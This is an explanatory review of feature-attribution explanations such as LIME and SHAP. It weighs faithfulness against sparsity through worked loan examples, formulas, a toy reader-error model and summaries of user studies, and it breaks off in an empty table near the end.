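# Faithfulness and sparsity in feature-attribution explanations: which helps people predict a model's output

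## Feature attributions, faithfulness, sparsity and the prediction task

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (such as an applicant's income, a word in a film review or a patch of an image) a signed weight for its contribution to that output. People use attributions when a model is too large to read directly. For example, an auditor might use them to check a credit model, or an engineer might use them to look for the cause of a wrong diagnosis.

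Researchers grade attributions on many properties, including faithfulness and sparsity. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches the way the model's output depends on its inputs. Sparsity is how few features have a non-zero weight. When a model uses many features, an explanation often cannot be both fully faithful and fully sparse, so its designer has to choose which to favor. One reasonable way to choose is to ask which property better helps people predict the model's output.

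### A loan decision in six numbers

Suppose a bank's model turns six facts about an applicant into a score and approves the loan when the score is positive. For one applicant the attribution looks like this:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Income | +4 |
| Existing debt | −3 |
| Missed payments | −2 |
| Years in current job | +1 |
| Savings | +0.6 |
| Age of oldest account | +0.5 |
| Total | +1.1 |

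The total is above zero, so the model approves. Anyone who can add can check this, which is much of the format's appeal.

The word "weight" is slightly ambiguous. The numbers in the table are contributions, which already take the applicant's own circumstances into account. Other attributions show a rate, the amount by which the score moves per unit of the feature, which the reader must multiply by the feature's value. At a rate of 0.08 per thousand dollars, an income of 50,000 dollars contributes +4. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, warn that the two kinds capture subtly different things and should be compared separately.

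In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, one of the two best-known methods for producing such numbers. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching features off at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The sum may contain at most K features. They note that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant and left other values to future work.

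The other method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. Because the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages it over all orders. These averages are the features' contributions, and together with the starting value they add up exactly to the model's output for that applicant.

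Feature contributions depend on that starting value. For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP contribution is its rate times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the average income is 30,000 dollars, the same applicant's income now contributes +1.6, and the other 2.4 is part of the starting value that all applicants share, even though the model hasn't changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort, including what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

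### Putting numbers on sparsity and faithfulness

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, write both properties as formulas. Theirs for sparsity is a count:

number of non-zero weights = Σᵢ 1[wᵢ ≠ 0]

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, and the bracket equals 1 if wᵢ is nonzero and 0 otherwise. The count is 6 for the loan table. A lower count means a sparser explanation, and an explanation is dense if most or all features have nonzero weights.

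Sparsity is also called compactness or low complexity, and faithfulness is called fidelity or correctness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the formulas behind such terms and found that the same word can refer to different quantities and that a single quantity can have several names. The paper defines complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but observes that the formulas used in practice measure some notion of size. The count is therefore a rough proxy for that effort, or cognitive load, since six whole numbers get the same score as six numbers with four decimals.

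There are two ways to make a dense explanation sparse. Truncation keeps the largest weights unchanged and drops the rest, so a three-feature version of the loan table would have weights of +4, −3 and −2. Refitting picks a few features and recomputes their weights to match the model as well as possible, so the weight for income might no longer be +4. LIME uses refitting. It selects K features and then computes their weights by least squares.

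American lenders face this choice because the law requires them to tell a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for these notices. It computes SHAP-like contributions for groups of related features and names the few groups that contributed most to the refusal. The notice has to be short, but the official reading of the rules also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered".

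Faithfulness takes a little more machinery. Nofshin and colleagues measure its opposite, a loss:

faithfulness loss = E[(f(x′) − w·x′)²], with x′ drawn from points near x

E is the average squared gap between the model's output and the explanation's weighted sum, taken over many applicants slightly different from the one in question. A smaller E means a more faithful explanation. For each of these neighbours (x′), the weighted sum (w·x′) is found by multiplying each of the neighbour's values by its weight and adding up the products. The weights here are rates, since contributions would already have one applicant's values built in. If the model (f) gives a neighbour 0.9 and the weighted sum is 1.4, the gap is 0.5 and its square is 0.25.

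The neighbours are needed to catch explanations that match the model for only one applicant. For example, an explanation that credited the whole +1.1 to savings and nothing to the other features would match the model perfectly for this applicant, but it would fail as soon as the income changed.

For yes-or-no decisions, Nofshin and colleagues use a second version, which counts how often the sign of the weighted sum disagrees with the model's decision. An explanation can do well on one version and badly on the other. If the model's score is 5 and the weighted sum is 1, the squared gap is 16, but both numbers mean approval. If the score is 0.2 and the sum is −0.2, the squared gap is only 0.16, but anyone relying on the explanation would predict the wrong decision.

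Nofshin and colleagues credit their formula to Yeh and colleagues, whose slightly different original compares the change in the model's output with the change that the weights imply, without comparing their levels. An explanation that was always 2 points too high would therefore get a perfect mark. It would help somebody who wants to know whether paying off debt raises the score, but could badly mislead them about whether the score is above zero.

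Two other kinds of measurement are common. In the first, researchers remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes, as it should if those features mattered. The difficulty is choosing values to replace them. Setting an applicant's income to zero, for example, is a more drastic edit than setting it to the average. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of attribution methods on such tests depend heavily on this choice.

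The other family needs data in which researchers planted the deciding feature, so that they can measure how much of the explanation falls on it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with artificial curves, and counts a highlight as 85 percent correct if 85 percent of its area is on the deciding stretch of the curve. With a trained model, the method also assumes that the model uses the planted feature, which high accuracy alone does not guarantee.

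These measures can give conflicting results for the same explanation, and so can different removal tests. For example, a model might approve anyone with either a high income or large savings, and an applicant might have both. An explanation naming only income does well if the test keeps income and deletes the other features, because income is enough for approval. It does badly if the test deletes only income, because the savings are still enough. Shanklin and colleagues prove a more general result about the keep-only test, the delete test and the measure of Yeh and colleagues. For any two of the three, there is a model and an input for which they rank a pair of explanations in opposite order.

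They trace the problem to the ambiguity of a list of weights, which can be read as a forecast of how the score will change, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out a set of features. Each reading needs its own test. If a person adds up weights to guess an output, the expected gap between the weighted sum and the output seems the natural measure, along with the sign version when the answer is yes or no. But a low score on one measure is weak evidence about the others, and experiments that "vary faithfulness" do not all vary the same thing.

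### The prediction task

Subhash and colleagues point out that a list of weights does not by itself yield a prediction. Someone has to work it out from the weights, by multiplying, adding or looking at the sign. Researchers call people's ability to do this simulatability, a term whose meaning has loosened over time.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "simulatability" strictly, to mean that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. This fits the common claim that sparse linear models are easier to interpret than dense ones, although Lipton adds that a linear model with enough features could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term more loosely, to mean the degree to which someone with the explanations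 can correctly predict the model's outputs.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tests of how well a person can simulate a model. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed this second task because free-form answers are hard to collect in bulk. Their participants see an edited input and predict the model's output. Most later work follows this version. Nofshin and colleagues, for instance, change one feature by a set amount and ask whether the output will fall.

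In the loan example, forward simulation means predicting whether the model approves this applicant, and counterfactual simulation means predicting what the model would decide if the applicant paid off a third of the debt.

The study by Baer and colleagues is typical. Participants completed 20 training trials, seeing the correct classification after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without feedback. Simulation accuracy is the share of test predictions that match the model's actual outputs. Half of the trials belonged to each class, so guessing would score 0.50 on average, the chance level. The even split also prevents participants from scoring well by always giving the same answer. If a model approved nine applicants in ten, always answering "approve" would score 90 percent.

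Prior knowledge is a less obvious shortcut. People have opinions about who repays loans, and a good model is usually right, so a participant who ignores the model and just judges who will repay will seem good at predicting its output. Hase and Bansal prevented this by showing equal numbers of cases the model got right and wrong. Baer and colleagues used abstract curves that nobody has opinions about.

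Even then, people pick up a fair amount from examples alone. Hase and Bansal therefore tested participants before and after they saw explanations and took the difference as the explanations' effect. Before seeing any explanation, participants correctly predicted about 63 percent of outputs on film reviews and 71 percent on income records, where chance was 50 percent. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after comparison for models that answer questions about a text. A study in which every participant gets some explanation, like that of Baer and colleagues, can show which explanation works better but not whether either is better than none.

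An explanation can also give away the answer, which matters a lot for attributions. LIME's display may include the predicted probability, and a complete list of contributions reduces forward simulation to addition. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another without explanations, though some participants reported trouble remembering what they had learned. Baer and colleagues kept the explanation in view, but their highlight marked only where the deciding feature lay, so participants still had to read the curve to tell which class it indicated. Accuracy reflects what a person has learned about the model and, if the explanation stays in view, how well they can use it during the test, including any arithmetic.

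### Why prediction stands in for understanding

Researchers ask people to predict a model's output because understanding is hard to observe directly and predictions are easy to score, even though people who use a model in practice can usually see its output. Baer and colleagues argue that, without outside knowledge, a person needs some grasp of the model's rule to predict its output better than chance. They treat support for prediction as a minimal requirement, since explanations that don't provide it in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in a messier one. Researchers could instead ask people how well they understood, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants' ratings of explanations predicted their accuracy.

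Prediction is still an imperfect stand-in. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well but described the wrong rule, perhaps because they had learned to use the explanation without learning much about the model, or because the right rule was hard to put into words. Prediction also leaves out questions that matter in their own right. Nofshin and colleagues describe a compliance officer who must find out whether a model used an applicant's gender at all. Even a weight on gender too small to change any decision would be a breach, so someone could predict every decision correctly and still miss it. Someone who predicts a model well also may not know when it is wrong, which is what a person working with it most needs to know.

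A faithful explanation, such as the full loan table, gives readers everything they need to predict the model's output of +1.1. But they must add six signed numbers, perhaps after six multiplications, and real models may have far more than six features. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect any user to comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if the user could inspect every weight. A sparse explanation is quick to use, but it may omit features that would change the decision. The three largest weights in the loan table add up to −1, a refusal, whereas the full table gives +1.1.

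The value of the extra information therefore depends on whether people use it, which depends partly on how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed time among the factors likely to determine what kind of explanation a task needs, and contrasted someone making a decision at a hospital bedside with a scientist who can spend days on a model's outputs. A loan officer with a few minutes can add up all six numbers, but one with only a few seconds may answer "approve" after seeing just the +4 at the top, which happens to be the right answer for this applicant.

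## When leaving features out costs accuracy, in theory

A short explanation can be as faithful as a long one. Nofshin and colleagues imagine a model that receives 100 features but decides only by whether the first one is above a threshold. Naming that feature explains the model completely, so the sparsest explanation is also the most faithful. They then imagine the opposite, a model that is a table with a separate output for every combination of 100 features. Every feature affects that model's output, so an explanation with fewer than 100 weights has to leave out at least one that matters.

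The conflict depends on how many features the model uses for the case at hand, which may be far fewer than it uses overall. One of the artificial models in the same study has three inputs. The third determines which of the other two is compared with 0.5. The model uses all three features across the full set of cases, but for most individual cases one feature and its cut-off are enough. A lender's model would work this way if it used credit score for some applicants and savings for others. However, the short explanation changes from applicant to applicant, so a reader can't learn one explanation and apply it to everyone.

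Many real models probably lie somewhere in between, relying heavily on a few features and slightly on many others.

### Limits and prices

One way to handle the trade-off in such models is to fix the length first and then be as faithful as that length allows:

minimise E[(f(x′) − w·x′)²], with at most K non-zero weights

Nofshin and colleagues use a general form of this problem, in which the explanation must first satisfy some property, such as sparsity, and then match the model as closely as possible. The second requirement is needed because an explanation whose weights are all zero is perfectly sparse but gives no information about the model.

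The other way is to charge a price for complexity. LIME's objective is a sum of two terms, the mismatch with the model near the input and a penalty for complexity. If the penalty is a fixed price λ for each feature, the problem becomes:

minimise E[(f(x′) − w·x′)²] + λ × (number of non-zero weights)

A feature is then worth including only if it lowers the mismatch by more than λ. LIME's limit of K features is a special case in which the penalty is zero up to K features and infinite beyond that.

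The penalty for each feature has to suit the scale on which mismatch is measured. In an appendix, Nofshin and colleagues give a formula that adds the number of non-zero weights to the share of decisions the explanation gets wrong. Each non-zero weight adds 1 to the total, while the share can fall by at most 1, so taken literally the formula would never favor any explanation over an empty one. They avoided this problem by fixing the number of non-zero weights at two.

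*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) also proposes optimising explanations directly for the properties a task needs. It considers robustness (how little the explanation varies between inputs) and smoothness alongside faithfulness and complexity, and argues that every explanation method has to trade these properties off somehow. Direct optimisation makes that choice explicit. Someone still has to choose K or λ, and because the right value depends on the reader, it can't be determined from the model or the data.

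### Truncation and refitting

Truncation is the simplest way to reach a given length. In the loan example it behaves erratically:

| Weights kept | Sum | Implied decision | Squared gap from +1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | Approve | 8.41 |
| 2 | +1 | Approve | 0.01 |
| 3 | −1 | Refuse | 4.41 |
| 4 | 0 | Refuse | 1.21 |
| 5 | +0.6 | Approve | 0.25 |
| 6 | +1.1 | Approve | 0 |

Two weights give almost exactly the right score, but adding the third gives the wrong decision. With four, the sum is 0, which is still a refusal because the score has to be positive. The two-weight version succeeds by luck, because the −2 for missed payments nearly cancels the three small positive contributions. Leaving out all four therefore changes the sum little, whereas leaving out only the positive ones lowers it by 2.1. Longer lists may well do better on average over many applicants, but not necessarily for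 a particular applicant.

It also matters whether the weights are contributions or rates. In a worked example from Nofshin and colleagues, a feature with a rate of −0.9 contributes 0.18 to the score, because its value is small, while one with a rate of −0.8 contributes −0.56. Their truncation ranks features by rate, so it keeps the first feature over the second, even though the first affects the score less.

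Refitting can be more accurate than truncation when features are correlated. Suppose a score falls by 3 for each standard deviation of debt and by 2 for each standard deviation of missed payments, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. If the explanation can include only debt, truncation leaves debt's weight at −3, and the average squared error from ignoring missed payments is 4. Refitting changes the weight to −4, because people with more debt also tend to have missed more payments, and the error falls to 3. With a correlation of 0.9, the error would fall to 0.76, and with no correlation, refitting would change nothing.

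However, if an applicant pays off one unit of debt and their record of missed payments stays the same, the score rises by 3, not by the refitted weight of 4. Refitting therefore makes a short list better for forward simulation but can make it worse for counterfactual simulation.

Whether refitting counts as more faithful also depends on the measure of faithfulness. *Transparent Trade-offs* describes a common one, gradient matching, which compares the explanation's weights with the model's slopes at the input (how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly). If the measure uses squared differences, the best list of K weights keeps the K largest slopes unchanged, so truncation is already optimal.

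Nofshin and colleagues print some optimised explanations of their three-input model. For one input, the dense and sparse versions are as follows, with a truncated version added for comparison:

| Explanation | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Sparse | −4.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Dense, truncated to two | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0 | 0 |

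The fourth weight appears to act as a constant, so the sparse version's sum changes sign when the first input reaches 0.5, the model's cut-off. The truncated version omits the constant. Since the inputs run from 0 to 1, its sum is never positive, and it implies the same decision for every case. Choosing the two features with the largest weights therefore doesn't give the best pair here.

This case is unusually favorable to the sparse version. The researchers knew the model's rule and wrote down the two weights it uses, which isn't refitting in the ordinary sense. They apparently multiplied those weights by four, which doesn't affect the sign. They also gave the dense version extra weights that the rule doesn't need, because otherwise the two versions would have been identical.

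### A reader who makes mistakes

A toy model can show how the best length depends on the reader. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any study.

Suppose a score is the sum of six contributions that vary independently from applicant to applicant, each averaging zero. Their typical sizes (standard deviations) are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.5, as in the loan table. The explanation always shows the k features with the largest typical sizes. The reader adds up everything shown, and each term brings a random slip with variance e, from misreading a number, say, or rounding it badly. The expected squared gap between the reader's answer and the model's score is then:

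error = k × e + the squared sizes of the omitted features, added up

The first part grows with the length of the list and the second part shrinks.

| Features shown | Error for a careful reader (e = 0.5) | Error for a careless or hurried reader (e = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.61 | 30.61 |
| 1 | 15.11 | 19.61 |
| 2 | 6.61 | 15.61 |
| 3 | 3.11 | 16.61 |
| 4 | 2.61 | 20.61 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 25.25 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 30.00 |

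The careful reader predicts best with four features and the hurried reader with two. The hurried reader who sees all six features does barely better than someone who ignores the explanation and always guesses the average score.

The table follows the rule that a feature is worth showing only if its squared size is greater than e. This is the penalised problem from earlier with λ equal to e, so λ is the error that one more number adds to the reader's mental calculation.

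The case for short lists assumes, among other things, that readers misjudge small numbers by as much as large ones. If mistakes were proportional to the number, so that a reader misjudged 4 by about 1 and 0.5 by about 0.125, every feature would remove more error than it added, and the full list would always be best. The case for short lists therefore depends on minor features taking nearly as much effort as major ones. That seems plausible for mental arithmetic, where +0.5 takes as long to read and add as +4, but less plausible for a bar chart, where a reader is unlikely to misjudge a short bar by much.

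The model also measures how close people get to the number, whereas most experiments ask for a yes or no. If the contributions and slips follow bell curves, the hurried reader would predict the right decision about 78 percent of the time with two features, 79 percent with three and 75 percent with six. The best length is then three features instead of two, and nearly doubling the squared error (from 15.61 to 30) lowers accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. For the careful reader, the difference between four features and six is about half a point. An experiment could easily be too small to detect these differences.

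Correlations between features affect which ones are worth showing. Suppose e = 0.5 and consider the two smallest features, savings and account age. If they are independent, both should be left out, since their squared sizes, 0.36 and 0.25, are below e. If their contributions have a correlation of 0.9, they usually push the score the same way, and omitting both adds 1.15 to the error instead of 0.61. Showing both adds 1.0 through slips. Showing only savings adds 0.75, and refitting its weight so that it also carries most of the effect of account age reduces this to about 0.55. A feature too small to include for its own effect can therefore be worth including as a stand-in for others.

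The assumption that the omitted features' contributions average zero is easier to drop. If those features add 2 points on average, the designer can add 2 to the starting value.

### Readers who shorten the list themselves

So far we have assumed that the reader uses every number in the explanation. A hurried reader given a dense list may instead use only the largest weights, which can be called self-truncation because it shortens the list even when the designer left it full. Nofshin and colleagues built this into one of their simulated readers, a program that adds up only the two terms with the largest weights, to represent people whom a long list might overwhelm.

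When readers self-truncate a dense explanation, they lose the information in the weights they ignore. They also rely on the remaining weights alone, although all the weights were chosen to match the model together.

How much accuracy is lost by leaving features out depends on the model. Nofshin and colleagues truncated explanations of a model that weighs ten features differently in different regions. With about nine weights, the explanation's implied decision disagreed with the model's in 5 percent of cases. With only the two largest, it disagreed in 45 percent, hardly better than chance. On their three-input model, by contrast, the sparse explanation had two weights and disagreed in 4 percent of cases, against 7 percent for the padded dense version. Keeping only the two largest weights from the dense row printed above gives the truncated row, which is useless. This is partly due to the padding,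 since one of those two weights has no role in the model's rule for that input. Any advantage for sparse explanations on this model, with simulated or real readers, therefore partly reflects this padding.

If a dense list is sorted by size, readers can truncate it themselves by stopping early, and those with more time can read on. Truncating it in advance therefore helps only if people fail to stop when they should, or if the extra rows slow them down or distract them. The toy model shows how much failing to stop could hurt accuracy, since the hurried reader's error nearly doubles when they add all six terms. Refitting changes the remaining numbers to make up for the missing features, which a reader can't do by stopping early. A refitted short list is therefore a stronger alternative to a dense list than a truncated one is.

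### What short lists lose on real data

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy refitted lists lose in *φ-Table*. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on each of seven datasets and ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP contributions. They then kept the top few features and fitted a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs. Their fidelity score is the share of the variation in the outputs that the weighted sum reproduces, so 1 is perfect. The same weights have to fit every case, which is harder than explaining one output at a time.

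They compared lists of three, five and seven features. Fidelity usually rose with length, and the largest gain often came between three and five features, as it did on the datasets for airfoil noise, Californian house prices, concrete strength and building energy efficiency. On air-quality data, fidelity barely rose, from 0.955 with three features to 0.958 with five. For concrete and bike rentals, longer lists fitted the model better, but the direction of some weights became less clear or the weights varied more when the researchers resampled the data.

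List length explains only part of the loss. In the main experiments, fidelity ranged from 0.98 for a power plant's output to 0.40 for bike rentals. The airfoil data has so few features that a list of five includes nearly all of them, yet fidelity was still only about 0.64. The remaining error comes from approximating the model with a weighted sum, so a longer list would not remove it. The effect was larger on the power-plant data when Kim and colleagues replaced the real target with an artificial one containing curves, waves and interactions between features. Fidelity fell to 0.07, even though the model's inputs were the same.

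Choosing features by the size of their contributions can also waste space in the explanation. In the house-price example, average household occupancy ranked second by SHAP, but its refitted weight was only −0.028, too close to zero to show the direction of its effect. This can happen when a feature has a large but nonlinear effect, raising the output in some cases and lowering it in others. A single weight then gives the reader almost no information about how the feature affects the output.

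When two features nearly duplicate each other, many ways of dividing the refitted weight between them fit almost equally well. Kim and colleagues prove that a small disturbance in the data can then shift the weights a lot, even if the fit is perfect. In their example, a correlation of 0.95 magnifies the disturbance twentyfold. The sum may still predict the output well, but the individual weights don't reliably show which of the two features matters.

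Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, approached the question from the other side and looked for the shortest lists that lose nothing. They studied models that raise alerts about attacks on mobile networks. For each of 268 correct alerts, they computed a minimal sufficient set, a group of features whose values guarantee the alert whatever the other features' values are. The software starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, restoring any whose removal would break the guarantee. They compared the size of one such set with the number of features to which SHAP gave a positive weight:

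| Features in the dataset | Features with positive SHAP weights | Features in a minimal sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The comparison somewhat favors the sufficient sets, because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted every positive SHAP weight, however tiny, and a designer would normally leave out the smallest ones. Even so, for a yes-or-no output, these sets are completely faithful in one sense while omitting most of the features.

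Truncating a SHAP list would not produce these minimal sets, however. For one type of network scan, two features appeared in more than 90 percent of the minimal sets but had an average SHAP contribution of zero. A sufficient set also has no weights, so a reader learns that certain values guarantee the alert but not what would happen if one of them changed. Perfect sufficiency can still require a long list, and few people could use 27 to 41 features. In the loan example the score clears the threshold by only 1.1, so a sufficient set would have to include every feature that could lower the score by that much on its own.

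### Useful simplification or false comfort

A simplified explanation might do harm beyond prediction errors if it gives people a false idea of how the model works. Babic and colleagues made this criticism in 2021 of methods that explain an opaque model by building a second, simpler one, and called the result "ersatz understanding". Their objection applies to dense explanations as well as sparse ones, but the problem seems to get worse with every feature a designer drops.

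Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the objection that explaining a model with a simpler one probably doesn't provide much understanding, because the simple model computes something different from the original and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher agrees that simple models have both defects but denies that these rule out understanding, because successful scientific models have them too.

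The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never attracted one another. This is false, and a more accurate equation exists, but students who learn the law still understand something about gases. Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations and thinks LIME's explanations can be idealisations too. These explanations are simple enough to follow, and a weight of zero can show that a feature makes no important difference. They can even leave out features that do make a difference, if those would obscure the pattern people care about. Biologists do something similar when they use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food.

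The comparison is weakest on what the reader knows. People who use the gas law know roughly when it works, and they know that it ignores the attraction between molecules. Someone who receives a three-line explanation of a loan decision may not know that anything has been left out, let alone how much the omitted contributions add up to. In the loan example, the sizes of the individual contributions are also misleading. Each of the three smallest looks negligible beside +4, but together they add 2.1 and reverse the decision. Fleisher also holds that the reasons given to a refused applicant must be the ones that actually drove the decision, and a shortened list can fail to meet that requirement. Mittelstadt and colleagues, whom Fleisher cites, noticed the same resemblance to scientific models and took it as a reason to doubt that most of these methods provide understanding.

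Fleisher could reply that the three-weight list is a bad idealisation, as some scientific models are. Fleisher concedes that good ones may be rare at present, partly because different methods often disagree about the same output, and proposes judging explanations as scientists judge models, by their predictive power among other things. This seems a reasonable standard, and it means that whether the list is a good idealisation depends on the task. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help can ignore savings, but someone trying to predict the decision needs to include them when the score is this close to zero.

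A designer can also add a row that sums up the omitted features. In the three-weight list, a row that reads "three other features: +2.1" brings the total back to +1.1, and the waterfall plots in SHAP's software include such a row. In the toy model, it removes all the omission error but adds one more slip. For the hurried reader, the largest feature plus a row for everything else gives an error of 10, compared with 15.61 for the best list without that row. The "everything else" row alone would reduce the error to 5, because it would be the model's score itself. The row therefore improves forward simulation partly by revealing the answer, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know what would happen if one of the hidden features changed.

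## Experiments that vary how many features people see

In the toy model, each extra number is another chance for the reader to make a mistake. Several experiments have tried to measure this effect by showing some people more features than others.

Researchers can shorten an explanation by building a simpler model and explaining all of it, or by keeping the model and explaining less of it. Suppose one bank scores applicants on income and debt alone, and another uses all six facts in the loan table. A two-row table explains the first bank's model completely but leaves out four of the features the second bank uses, so someone who relies on it will sometimes predict the second bank's decision wrongly. Either kind of experiment can show whether people cope better with short lists. The best-known experiments mostly changed the model, but only shortening the explanation of a fixed model tests the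 trade-off between faithfulness and sparsity, because only then does shortening the list make it less faithful.

### Two weights or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiments used a model that estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

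Each weight was an amount per unit of a feature, so participants had to multiply it by the feature's value. With two features, the model's price was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet came to $1,015,000, which the display rounded to $1 million. With eight features, participants had six more products to calculate and add.

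Participants first practiced on ten apartments, for which they saw the model's predicted price and the real price. They then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments, with the model still on screen. The simulation error was the average gap between their guess and the model's prediction over ten ordinary apartments.

People who saw two weights had the smallest errors. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth. The approximate effect sizes below are calculated from the published test statistics. They are in standard deviations of participants' average errors, and a negative number means smaller errors than the average across the four groups.

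| Display | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | −0.66 | −0.74 |
| Two features, weights hidden | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Eight features, weights visible | +0.44 | +0.51 |

People who saw two weights had a lower average error than people who saw eight, by more than one standard deviation, which is a large difference. If the errors followed a bell curve, a random person who saw two weights would have a smaller error than a random person who saw eight about 80 percent of the time.

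People who saw all eight weights did somewhat worse than people who saw none, even though they had the exact formula in front of them and the others had only an impression from practice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, so it deserves less confidence than the main finding, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. The hurried reader in the toy model had similar trouble with the full list.

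The short list belonged to a simpler model, but the researchers built the eight-feature model by keeping the two-feature model's weights and constant and adding six more weights. Dropping those six features from the long list therefore gives the short list, with very little loss of faithfulness. On the ten ordinary test apartments, the two models' prices differ by about $32,000 on average before rounding and are identical after it. The experiment shows how much a short list helps when it is almost as faithful as the long one, but not how much faithfulness would be worth giving up for that help.

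Readers may also struggle to shorten a long list themselves. Participants shown eight weights could have ignored six of them and reached the same rounded price, yet they made the largest errors, perhaps because they didn't know which six to ignore. A rate of $1,000 per square foot looks small beside $350,000 per bathroom, but floor area added more to the price of every ordinary test apartment. A list of contributions sorted by size would have made it easier to tell which features to ignore.

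Predicting the model more accurately didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people shown a two-feature model with its weights followed its prices no more closely than people shown an eight-feature model without its weights, although most people would have done better by copying the model. The researchers also tested whether people noticed a serious mistake. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The number of features had little effect on how much people corrected the price.

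Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with the weights overlook the unusual layout. People who saw the weights may instead have predicted the model's inflated price more accurately and then stayed close to their own prediction. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the prediction step, and visible weights still made people correct the price less. When a message pointed out the unusual layout, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which fits the overload explanation. Visible weights also did no detectable harm in the third experiment, where 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model.

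### Longer rules and more arithmetic

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, showed participants sets of if-then rules instead of weights. Participants worked out which foods or medicines a program would recommend to aliens, a setting nobody has prior knowledge of. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's recommendation. Another experiment varied the number of new concepts, combinations of conditions that recur in the rules and sometimes have their own names. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments but kept only the 52 to 70 in each who passed the practice questions.

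Each extra line added about 1 second to the response time, each extra term about 2 seconds, and each new concept about 6 seconds. Two new concepts therefore added more time than going from 2 lines to 10. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings, but that of length in only one. The number of items is therefore a rough guide to effort at best, because some items take much more work than others.

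None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over harder explanations instead of making more mistakes. Dropping everyone who failed the practice questions may also have hidden some errors. In an earlier round of the project, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and did find slightly lower accuracy with longer rule sets. It seems that longer explanations mainly slow people down, unless a deadline prevents them from taking more time.

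The type of question mattered more than the length of the explanation. In the experiments on length, participants found it harder to say how a changed input would affect the result than to predict a recommendation. Their odds of answering correctly were about a quarter as high, or lower, and they took 14 to 21 seconds longer.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured the work more directly. They counted the operations, such as additions and comparisons, that a computer performs to get from an input to a model's output. They then asked 1,000 people to do the same calculation by hand for a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions), a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network. Afterwards, participants predicted the output for a slightly changed input without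 redoing the whole calculation. These are the results for the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried:

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
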